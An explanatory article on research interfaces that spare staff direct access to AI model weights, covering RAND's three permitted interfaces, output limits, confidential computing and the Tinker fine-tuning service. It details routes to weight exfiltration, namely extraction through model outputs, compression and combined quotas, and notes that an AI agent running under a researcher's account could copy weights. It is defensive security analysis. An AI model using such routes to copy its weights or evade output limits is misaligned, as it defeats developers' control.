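# Research interfaces that replace direct access to AI model weights

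## Model weights, and what researchers do with them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and a program that can run them has the model. Researchers at AI companies routinely use the weights to train the model further, test it, and study how it arrives at its answers. They usually load the weights onto a machine and run their own code there, which also makes it possible for each researcher to copy the weights. A *mediated interface* is a service that instead carries out a researcher's operations on the model and returns the results, while the weights stay where they are.

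### A layer with six weights

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by the layer's weights, adds up the products and passes on a new list. Real layers do more than this, but only the multiplication matters here.

In a toy example, a model can answer with only three tokens, "tea", "milk" and "sand". When someone types "She drank a cup of", the earlier layers turn those words into two numbers, 2 and 1. Such intermediate numbers, which the model computes afresh for each input, are its *activations*. The last layer has six weights, two for each token.

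| Next token | Weight on the first activation | Weight on the second activation | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 69% |
| milk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| sand | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6% |

The score for "tea" is 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Scores like this are called *logits*. A standard formula turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

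Training usually measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right token, which is 1.37 here if the training text continues with "milk". A *gradient* is how fast that error changes as one weight changes. In a layer like this one, a weight's gradient is its token's probability (minus 1 if that token was the right one) times the activation. For the first "milk" weight, the gradient is (0.25 − 1) × 2, or about −1.5, so raising that weight slightly reduces the error. Subtracting a tenth of its gradient from each of the six weights raises the first "milk" weight from 0.5 to about 0.65 and the probability of "milk" from 25% to 40%. The activations also have gradients (here 0.29 and 0.03), which training uses to adjust the weights in earlier layers.

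Training a model from scratch means repeating that step over an enormous amount of text. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller and more specialized set of examples. In the variant called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the gradients make high-scoring answers more likely.

*Interpretability* research studies what the numbers inside a model are doing. A simple experiment is to overwrite an activation and see how the output changes. If the first activation in the toy model is changed from 2 to 0, the logits become 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and "sand" has the highest. A researcher might guess that the first activation represents something like "the next word is a drink", then test the guess on other sentences. Experiments like this need access to the middle of the computation, which a chat window doesn't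 give.

Real models are much larger than the toy. *Kimi K3*, the description that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes with its open-weight model of July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. K3 has 7,168 activations at each layer for each token, compared with the toy's two. Its vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, each with its own logit, so a last layer built like the toy's would alone hold about 1.1 billion weights.

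### What a copy is worth

At four bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a post on his software blog, gives the size of the published files as 1.56 terabytes. That is small for something so valuable. The files would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer them in about three and a half hours.

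Producing the weights is the expensive part. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

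Even that leaves out most of the cost, because a developer also pays for the experiments that show which final run is worth doing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind its released models. Spending has since risen a great deal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that presumably includes the cost of serving customers. Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for the training and also benefits from the experiments, including the ones that failed.

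A thief who has the weights needs little else. RAND names two things: enough computing power to run the model, and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know. It also thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

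K3 gives a fair idea of the computing power needed, since anyone may download it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a widely used program for running models, gives a single command that starts K3 on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. K3 needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200 chips. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two servers with even older H200 chips, after one of the two programs the user tried failed while loading the weights. By Willison's count, seven providers were selling access to K3 on the day its weights came out.

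K3 is also a capable model. In Moonshot AI's own tests, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading closed models at the time. It was well behind Fable 5 on some other tests. The comparison with theft somewhat overstates how easily a thief could run a stolen model, because K3's users had a published architecture and software that specialists had already adapted to it. A thief would have to do that engineering alone. But a thief can tolerate a slow and clumsy set-up, and a state or a large company could certainly afford a good one.

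A copy also comes without the developer's controls. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, limit their number, keep logs and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's server. The new owner can fine-tune the copy until it no longer refuses anything, and the company has no way to recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

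### The ordinary way of working

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning a model on customer-service transcripts makes it more likely to flatter people. She writes a script, usually in Python, and runs it on a shared cluster. The script loads the weights from shared storage into the chips' memory, runs the transcripts through the model, computes gradients and updates the weights. It periodically saves a checkpoint, which may be a complete new set of weights, so that she doesn't lose the whole run if it crashes. Afterwards she loads the last checkpoint and asks the model test questions. A colleague in interpretability would load the same files and add a few lines of code to record or overwrite activations as the model runs.

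This routine is hard to police because everything in it is legitimate. The researcher's script can do whatever her account can do. The command that saves a checkpoint to a project folder could also save it somewhere she could later take it from, and the file would not stand out because very large files are common on a research cluster. She could also run the model without leaving a record of what she asked it, or train a variant that nobody else knows about. An intruder who has stolen her password could do the same, as could an AI agent that writes and runs experiments under her account.

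RAND observes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give full access to the weights. This seems to be mostly for convenience. Letting people run any code they like on a model is the quickest way for them to try out ideas, and research groups adopted this practice when a stolen model would have mattered much less.

### Using, running code, copying

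Having "access" to a model can mean at least three things, and arguments about security go wrong when people confuse them.

*Using* the model means sending it inputs and getting back text, or perhaps logits. Every customer has this permission, and a competitor can misuse it by collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three agencies accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Denain and Wu mention one such campaign, in which Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. The imitation has its own weights, which the imitator still has to pay to train.

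The researcher in the example is *running arbitrary code beside the weights*, which allows any experiment. *Copying* means taking the weights somewhere else. Few people have a legitimate reason to do this, but setting up a new data centre is one. Unauthorised copying out of the systems where a developer keeps its weights is called *exfiltration*.

On an ordinary cluster, anyone allowed to run code on the weights can in effect copy them, because code that can read the weights can also send them elsewhere. An *output limit* caps how much data may leave the machine, so a researcher can still run any computation on the weights but can take only a little data away. RAND therefore sets separate quotas, allowing up to 100 people to run arbitrary code under an output limit and up to 20 to make copies. The term *raw access* is best reserved for two dangerous kinds of access, which are reading the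 weights directly and running arbitrary code on a machine that holds them without an output limit.

A service that never sends out its model's weights as a file can still let users copy them, if its interface allows enough access. Someone who can choose the toy layer's activations and read its logits needs only two queries to recover all six weights. Activations of 1 and 0 return the first column of the table, and 0 and 1 return the second. A full-sized network that accepts only text is far harder to copy this way, and the experts RAND consulted were very unsure how feasible such attacks are.

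### Security levels, and where insiders come in

How much of this a developer needs to worry about depends on whom it wants to keep out. RAND sorts protection into five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
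- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups.
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND considered this level out of reach.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND includes insiders in its threat model only from SL3, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, where the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights and researchers may have put further copies on their own servers. At SL3 RAND rules this out, and even authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly. RAND expects the change to help against outsiders too, since many of them get in by posing as an employee or taking over an employee's computer.

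The obvious remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to cut it. Some believed the weights could not be secured without drastic cuts, while others believed such cuts were unnecessary or would hinder research too much. RAND itself believes more constrained interfaces can considerably ease the trade-off between security and research, and it outlines three ways to work on weights without copying them.

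Researchers need gradients and activations as well as text, so a mediated interface has to offer them much more than a customer gets, while stopping short of raw access to the weights. Whether a developer gains much by building one depends on what research it can't support and how many people still need raw access once everyone else has switched to it.

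## RAND's three ways to work on weights without copying them

RAND's proposals take up about a page in an appendix to its 2024 study, under the heading "Permitted Interfaces". They belong to SL3, where even authorised staff lose direct access to the weights. People work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and every such interface must meet at least one of three conditions:

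- A: the interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse for extracting the weights.
- B: researchers run whatever code they like, but very little data can leave the machine.
- C: researchers run whatever code they like and get as much output as they like, on computers with no connection to the outside.

A security team may decide that one of these three ways is too weak, or add others. The three ways do not cover setting up a full copy of the weights in a new data centre, and RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each such copy.

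### Where the proposals came from

RAND relied on expert judgement and published evidence about real attacks, and did not build or test the interfaces. It interviewed 32 people (31 in the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six national-security specialists from government, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

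RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer for its weights and asked the experts how likely attackers of five different strengths were to succeed with each. The scores ran from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%), and the experts could debate them at in-person workshops. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against, and revised the scheme over repeated consultations.

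RAND's recommendations are a compromise, and it warns that not every expert supports all of them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's figures for output limits are therefore best read as informed suggestions.

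### Interface A: reviewed functions

For customers, and for staff who only need answers, interface A is much like the service that developers already sell. Text goes in, and tokens or logits come out. Fine-tuning needs more, and RAND suggests two further functions for trusted researchers. The researcher with the customer-service transcripts would use them roughly like this:

1. Her program turns the transcripts into *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the model's first layer, and sends them to the server.
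2. The forward function runs the embeddings through the model and returns the results of the final layer.
3. On her own machine, her program compares those results with the transcripts and works out how fast the error changes as each result changes.
4. She sends these gradients to the backpropagation function, which carries them back through the layers and returns the gradients of the inputs.

Because the researcher computes the error herself, she can score the model's output however she likes, and the server never has to run her code.

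But input gradients alone don't fine-tune a model. In the toy layer with six weights, the backpropagation function would return 0.29 and 0.03, the gradients of the two activations. Fine-tuning needs the gradients of the weights, such as the −1.5 for the first "milk" weight. RAND doesn't say where the weights would be updated. The server could do it, since by then it has everything needed to compute the weight gradients. Someone would then have to tell the server how big a step to take, when to save a checkpoint and whose version of the model to load next, and RAND describes no function for any of this.

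Alternatively, the weights can stay fixed while the researcher trains something small that she keeps on her own side. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, a system that already works this way. Volunteers each hold a few layers of a large open model and run the whole model together. A Petals server returns gradients for the activations it receives but never updates its own weights. Users train either a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of learned embeddings placed before the text, or an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. Many users can train on the same server at once without interfering with each other.

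Petals also shows roughly how much this arrangement slows a model down. On three A100 chips, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, generated 1.7 tokens a second through Petals over a fast network, compared with 2.5 when all three chips were in one server. Speed fell by only about a tenth for the large batches that fine-tuning uses, but by more than half over a slow connection with long delays. RAND's two functions would allow less than Petals does, because they run the whole model in one go. A researcher could train a soft prompt at the input or a small model that reads the results, but nothing in between.

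Petals shows that people can train through functions like RAND's. It isn't evidence that the functions keep weights secret, because anyone could download BLOOM. Petals users even hold part of the model themselves, the table that turns tokens into embeddings. This table and a similar one at the output end make up under 3% of BLOOM's weights. RAND doesn't mention who would hold the embedding table for a secret model.

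### How a harmless function can leak

A function can pass a quick inspection and still leak the weights. RAND's simplest example is a function that returns the weight at a given position. A single call reveals almost nothing, but someone who can call it for every position can get the whole model.

Less blatant functions can leak for a similar reason. Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, so it reveals a little about them. The amount depends on how freely the caller can design the question and how precise the answer is, which is why the toy layer's weights could be recovered so quickly.

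RAND also warns against letting callers run the model with any loss function (the formula that measures the model's error) and get back the result. Interface A lets the researcher use any loss function too, but it runs on her own machine, where it can use only the model's outputs. The concern seems to be that a loss function running on the server that holds the weights could use anything the server can read.

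Reviewers therefore have to consider long sequences of calls, possibly spread over several accounts, and how one function might combine with another, which is much harder than checking that a piece of code doesn't copy a file. It isn't clear that RAND's own two functions would pass, because they accept embeddings that no real text would produce and return detailed numbers. RAND gives no argument that this is safe, and it lists extraction through gradients and model outputs as an open problem in its discussion of SL5.

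Even interfaces that offer much less access carry this risk. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary customer access to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, up to some mathematical ambiguity, for under $20. That layer is only a small part of each model, but OpenAI had kept it secret.

RAND also calls for at least two people to approve any change to the interface's code, for the developer to monitor how people use the interface, and for outside specialists to try to break it. These precautions can slow research, because a new kind of experiment may need a new function, and the researcher then has to wait while the security team works out what that function could leak.

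### Interface B: any code, little output

Interface B avoids most of that review. A researcher uploads code and data to a server that holds the weights, and her code may do anything with them. To protect the weights, the connection that returns results limits total output. RAND suggests a limit of, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.

It gives two examples of this. The server's output connection could carry at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, sending out the files of Moonshot AI's K3 would take about 445 years. Alternatively, each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a firm cap on the number of accounts, such as 50.

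A monthly quota of one gigabyte is large for text but small for activations, the raw numbers a model computes internally. RAND puts human reading speed at no more than about 100 bits a second, and at that rate a gigabyte would take two and a half years to read. At 16 bits each, K3's activations for a single token come to about 14 kilobytes per layer, or 1.3 megabytes for all 93 layers. The quota would therefore cover the full activations for about 750 tokens, roughly a page of text.

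A researcher often wouldn't need to download the activations. She can upload her analysis with the experiment, run it over millions of activations on the server, and download only a graph or a table of scores. A model she has fine-tuned can stay on the server too. The quota causes more trouble when she doesn't yet know what she is looking for and wants to browse. RAND expects that developers may have to write software to save data and to keep people from using up a quota by accident.

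### How long a theft would take

The times below come from dividing an amount of data by a rate, because RAND doesn't calculate how long these limits would delay a thief. They assume a one-terabyte model with 16 bits per weight, so a copy rounded to four bits per weight takes up 250 gigabytes. The last column assumes a thief needs only a tenth of the original terabyte.

| Output allowed | Per year | Full model (1,000 GB) | Four-bit copy (250 GB) | A tenth (100 GB) |
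|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| The 1% target | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| One researcher at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 21 years | 8 years |
| Fifty researchers at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The quota looks strong against a lone thief, who would need about 21 years to take even a four-bit copy, and by then the model would be worthless. But fifty full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, when the target for the total is under 1%. At that rate, thieves could take a four-bit copy in five months.

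So RAND's examples are inconsistent for a model of this size. RAND does consider several researchers stealing at once, and says the time required would make theft less feasible or less useful. That is true of two or three researchers. Fifty are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who took over the system that manages the quotas wouldn't need their cooperation. To stay within the 1% target, fifty people would have to share ten gigabytes a year, or about 17 megabytes a month each. Larger models ease the problem somewhat, since fifty quotas would need about 31 months to carry K3's files.

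RAND recognizes that a thief needs less data than the full weight files contain. Models still work fairly well at four bits per weight, so RAND tells developers to assume four-bit weights even if they store more precise ones. Many models also use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only some parts of the model process each token. A portion of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND expects people to find further ways to reduce the amount of data needed, so it recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, and preferably smaller still.

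Ten is a narrow margin. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 makes the data four times smaller, and taking only a quarter of the weights would make it sixteen times smaller in total. (The saving is smaller if the developer already stores the model at four bits.) Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could compress weights to well below four bits each with little loss, by sixteenfold or more in their tests on a small open model. A developer setting a limit today should probably allow for much more compression than RAND's minimum.

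RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, though it says this could change. Output limits also depend on dangerous models being large. If a ten-gigabyte model became dangerous, a single researcher could extract all of it in ten months without exceeding their quota, and RAND accepts that output limits might then stop being workable.

### Interface C: an isolated room

In the third approach, the researcher works in the same place as the weights, on a computer or small network with no outside connection. USB ports, Bluetooth and similar connections are switched off, and guards or other security measures keep electronic storage from going in or out. Inside, she can run any code and look at as much output as she wants.

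This approach suits work that is awkward through interface B, such as recording every activation for a million tokens and spending the afternoon looking through them. RAND calls it promising for the most flexible needs, but more expensive and harder to scale. A researcher has to travel to the room and probably can't use her normal tools for looking things up or sharing work. Unless someone approves a transfer, she can presumably take out only what she remembers or has written on paper.

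The room's security depends on people being able to carry data out only slowly, since nobody can memorise a terabyte. RAND worries that it may become harder to be sure that a person entering the room has no digital device on them.

Isolation is also hard to maintain. Operators of many classified networks automatically test whether anything inside can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections turned up about 300 times a year. RAND also cites a count of 17 malware families, discovered over 15 years, that used USB devices to get into isolated networks. Analysts suspect state-backed groups in every case, so such malware is mainly a problem above SL3. The draft SL5 standard, discussed later, goes much further in isolating a network.

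### Existing tools fit none of the three

RAND admits that popular debugging and interpretability software meets none of its conditions.

The problem seems to be where people run this software, since it could presumably run with few changes on an output-limited server or in an isolated room.

Interface A is harder to use for interpretability research. RAND suggests functions for generating text and for fine-tuning, but none for reading or overwriting an activation in the middle of the model. Someone would have to write such functions and persuade a security team that they don't leak the weights. Until then, a researcher studying a model's internals has to accept a data quota or go to the room. This affects safety research, among other work, so it is a significant gap in a proposal meant to reduce the conflict between security and research.

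### What SL4 adds

SL3 limits output only for people who use interface B. At SL4, where the attackers include leading state-backed groups, the limit covers all output from the protected installation that holds the weights. The installation may be one machine or a whole data centre, and its total output over all network connections each year must stay below a set fraction of the weights' size. RAND suggests 5% and says the figure needs more research.

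The hardware has to enforce this limit, for instance through cables that can't carry more, so that even an intruder with full control of the server's software can't send data faster. For the one-terabyte model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, so an intruder would need five years to extract a four-bit copy and two years to extract a tenth of the model. RAND seems to mean 5% for each installation, though, so an attacker who had broken into twenty of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

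Every connection to the outside must also pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and supports only a simple set of requests to query the model and, if necessary, train it. Changes to the interface's code must wait for a review period, for example at least 24 hours, so that several people have a chance to stop a malicious one. RAND also suggests adding a little random noise to the model's outputs, although it considers such defences less reliable than the rest. Noise too small for a customer to notice could still hinder a researcher comparing small differences in logits.

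RAND's experts agreed most about *confidential computing*. Encryption easily protects weights in storage, but a model can't ordinarily run on encrypted weights because the calculations need direct access to their values, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the chip that the rest of the machine's software can't access. RAND wants the decryption key to be created inside that area and never leave it. The area should run only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and the code should output only the model's response. RAND also wants protection against physical tampering, which the AI chips of 2024 did not yet provide.

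Taken literally, these measures would rule out most uses of interface B, though RAND doesn't say so. A gateway that accepts only simple requests would not let a researcher upload her own script, and a chip that runs only audited code would not run it. Most research at SL4 would probably use reviewed functions, with the rest moved to an isolated room.

### Do output limits work?

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and thought a developer could adopt them without much inconvenience to legitimate users. Others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't give either side's reasons or resolve the disagreement.

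*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains the case for limits. If only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Few other defences offer such a guarantee, because most stop only the attacks that somebody thought of.

The guarantee holds only if the limit covers every route by which data can leave and is small compared with the amount a thief needs. The second condition also restricts legitimate users. Fifty gigabytes a year, the SL4 allowance for a one-terabyte model, is only 1.6 kilobytes a second. At about 17 bits per token, that is about 750 tokens a second, shared among everyone the installation serves. If each customer received 5,000 words a day, it could serve about 10,000 customers, far fewer than a popular service has.

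Rinberg and colleagues compressed the text of real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, which would raise the number of customers to about 100,000. On sets of maths and programming problems, asking a model to rewrite its answers concisely before compressing them brought the size down to 3 or 4%, with little effect on accuracy. Text generally compresses better than weights do, so a developer who compresses the text can set a tighter limit that hinders a thief more than a customer. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that a thief who wants the model's outputs can use the same methods to fit more of them into the same number of bits.

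Their most radical idea looks less convincing. A very tight output limit lets a powerful model send out only yes-or-no answers, while a weaker model outside asks the questions and writes the reply. In their tests, Claude Haiku asked ten questions and Claude Opus answered them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this let Haiku solve 23% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not. But Haiku solved 19% of them by answering its own questions. On a much harder exam, the figures were 8% and 6.5%. Opus also had the correct answers to refer to. Most of the improvement seems to come from making Haiku check its work, and little from Opus's answers.

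None of this helps researchers much, since they often need numbers instead of text. Petals halved the size of the activations it sent with no noticeable effect on the generated text, but that is far less than a factor of ten. An SL4 limit would also apply to interface A. If K3 were a secret model, a limit of 5% of its files per year would allow 78 gigabytes, enough to return one list of 7,168 input gradients for each of about five million tokens. All the installation's researchers and customers would have to share that, and a single fine-tuning project could use it up. Fine-tuning under such a limit would make sense only if the server did the whole job and sent back little more than a progress report.

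Even a good output limit protects only large amounts of data. A researcher limited to a gigabyte a month would need decades to take out the model, but could leave on the first day with a full description of how the company trained it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, covers the methods and design knowledge behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. It recommends that developers protect the weights first and then add measures to protect this knowledge.

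## Fine-tuning through a service: Thinking Machines' Tinker

RAND's sketch of a fine-tuning interface does not specify who would update the weights or where. Tinker, a commercial service, updates them on the server. The American start-up Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched it on 1 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). Most models on Tinker are publicly available to download, and customers use the service mainly to avoid running their own AI chips. But they can do a great deal of training research without direct access to the weights, so a developer with secret weights could offer its own staff something similar.

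### Smaller calls than before

Other companies already sold fine-tuning. A customer of OpenAI's service, for example, submits training data, and OpenAI trains the model on it with its own algorithm. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this great for people who want exactly that algorithm, but inflexible. A researcher with a new idea about training usually wants to change the algorithm.

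Tinker breaks training into smaller calls, and the user writes the program that strings them together. Four calls do most of the work:

- `forward_backward` runs examples through the model and computes gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the weights.
- `sample` generates text from the model as it currently stands.
- `save_state` saves the weights and the optimiser's records, so that training can resume later. (The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.)

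Take the researcher who wants to know whether customer-service transcripts make a model flatter people. Her script runs on an ordinary computer without AI chips. Going by Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference page for the current version, one step of supervised training works like this:

1. Her script turns a batch of transcripts into tokens and marks the ones the model should learn to predict, which here are the company's replies.
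2. It sends the batch with `forward_backward` and names a loss function from a standard list, such as the negative logarithm used for the toy model.
3. The server runs the model, computes the gradients and adds them to a running total. The weights stay the same for now.
4. Her script calls `optim_step` with a learning rate, say 0.0001, which sets how far the weights should move.
5. The server updates the weights, and her script sends the next batch.

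In the toy layer, `forward_backward` would compute the gradient of −1.5 for the first "milk" weight, and `optim_step` would raise that weight. The researcher can send several batches before each update, change the learning rate halfway through, or drop transcripts that the model already predicts well, all without asking the provider for a new feature.

### A reinforcement-learning step

Suppose she now wants to train the flattery out again. She has no model answers to copy, only a grader that can tell an honest reply from a flattering one. The product page, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, describes a loop that would suit her:

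| Stage | Her computer | The server |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Sends a batch of customers' messages | Generates several replies to each, using a snapshot of the weights |
| Grade | Scores the replies | |
| Compute gradients | Sends the replies and their scores | Computes the gradients |
| Update | Calls `optim_step` | Changes the weights |
| Refresh | Asks for a new snapshot | Uses the updated weights for the next replies |

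A common way to use the scores is to compare replies to the same message. Suppose the model answers four times, and the grader scores two honest replies 1 and two flattering ones 0. Her script subtracts the average, 0.5, from each score, so the honest replies get +0.5 and the flattering ones −0.5. The update then makes honest replies more likely and flattering ones less likely. The grader can be a set of tests, another model or a group of people, because only its scores go to the server.

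### Loss functions that stay at home

RAND warned against letting callers run their own loss functions beside the weights. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker runs them on the user's computer instead. The server runs the batch and returns the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each target token. The user's computer calculates the loss and how fast it changes with each log probability, then sends back only those rates. The server runs the batch again with a much simpler loss, which multiplies each log probability by its rate and adds up the results. By the chain rule of calculus, this gives the same gradients for the weights as the user's own loss, however complicated that was.

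For example, a user might penalise the square of the log probability. For "milk" in the toy model the log probability is −1.37, so the loss is 1.88 and its rate of change with respect to the log probability is 2 × −1.37, or −2.74. The log probability rises 1.5 times as fast as the first "milk" weight, so that weight's gradient is −2.74 × 1.5, or about −4.1. The server can compute this gradient from −2.74 without having the formula for the loss.

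The current version of Tinker can also run some custom losses on the server, which saves the extra pass. This is much closer to what RAND warned about. A developer with secret weights would have to restrict such losses tightly or leave the option out.

Otherwise, Tinker's training calls reveal less than RAND's two functions would. Users send tokens (or images, for some models) instead of embeddings of their own design, and they get back one number per target token instead of thousands of gradients. But users may name several target tokens for the same position, so someone who worked through the whole vocabulary could collect the kind of numbers that Carlini and colleagues used to recover a model's last layer. An internal service would probably need to cap such requests.

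### How LoRA lets users share a model

Tinker doesn't actually change the model's original weights. It uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a small adapter to go with them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives the formula:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's tables of weights, with *n* rows and *n* columns. B has *n* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *n* columns, and their product BA is the same size as W. *r* is the adapter's *rank*, which defaults to 32 in Tinker. In practice the software also multiplies BA by a constant. B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect.

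If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, B and A each contain 4,096 × 32 numbers, for a total of 262,144, or about 1.6% as many as W.

A rank-one adapter for the toy layer shows how so few numbers can be enough. It has two numbers in A, one for each activation, and three in B, one for each token. If A is 0.5 and 0.25, and B is −0.28 for "tea", 0.30 for "milk" and −0.02 for "sand", the adapter raises the two "milk" weights by 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. Apart from rounding, it changes all six weights by the same amounts as the full gradient step. A rank of one is always enough for the gradient from a single token. Thousands of different examples produce gradients in many directions, however, and a low-rank adapter can follow only some of them.

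Because W never changes, one copy of it can serve many users. The server multiplies everybody's activations by the same W and adds each user's small correction. With full fine-tuning, each user would need a separate copy of the model, plus memory for every weight's gradient and optimiser state. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

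### When LoRA is good enough

Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret* in September 2025, just before the launch. The company had an interest in the answer, but its experiments were careful. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, using ranks from 1 to 512. It tried a range of learning rates for every rank and for full fine-tuning, so that neither method would lose because of a bad setting. This mattered because LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The *LoRA Primer* warns that people who keep their full fine-tuning rate often conclude that LoRA works poorly.

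High-rank adapters learned about as well as full fine-tuning, step for step. Lower-rank adapters did too at first, but learned more slowly as they ran out of capacity. As a very rough rule, LoRA works well if the adapter has at least as many numbers as there are tokens to learn. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, a rank-256 adapter on all layers has 700 million numbers, so one at rank 32 should have about 88 million. That is more than enough if the researcher has 50,000 transcripts with 500 tokens of replies in each, or 25 million tokens to learn, but far too few for training a model from scratch on trillions of tokens.

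Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. On two sets of maths problems, even rank-one adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this, because each attempt at a problem is marked only right or wrong, which gives about one bit of information. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters.

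LoRA also learned less well than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising its rank didn't help, although both methods did best with small batches. It did worse, too, when Thinking Machines applied it only to the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the larger layers that process each token separately.

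Later tests mostly support these findings. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments on Qwen3-4B and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, tested LoRA on writing up medical consultations. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while ranks of 8 and above kept up.

Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can score equally and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways. In research on what fine-tuning does to a model, a finding about a LoRA-trained model may therefore not hold for one that the developer has fully fine-tuned.

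### The case for an internal service

Redwood Research wants AI developers to build something like Tinker for their own staff. Thinking Machines had given Redwood early access to Tinker in return for bug reports and the use of Redwood's name in the launch announcement. Redwood believes most researchers who fine-tune models still run their scripts on machines that hold the weights. With an internal service, a researcher's script would run on a machine without the weights, and she would have to break into the server that holds them to steal them. Redwood thinks defending a server is far easier than preventing people from misusing weights they can already read.

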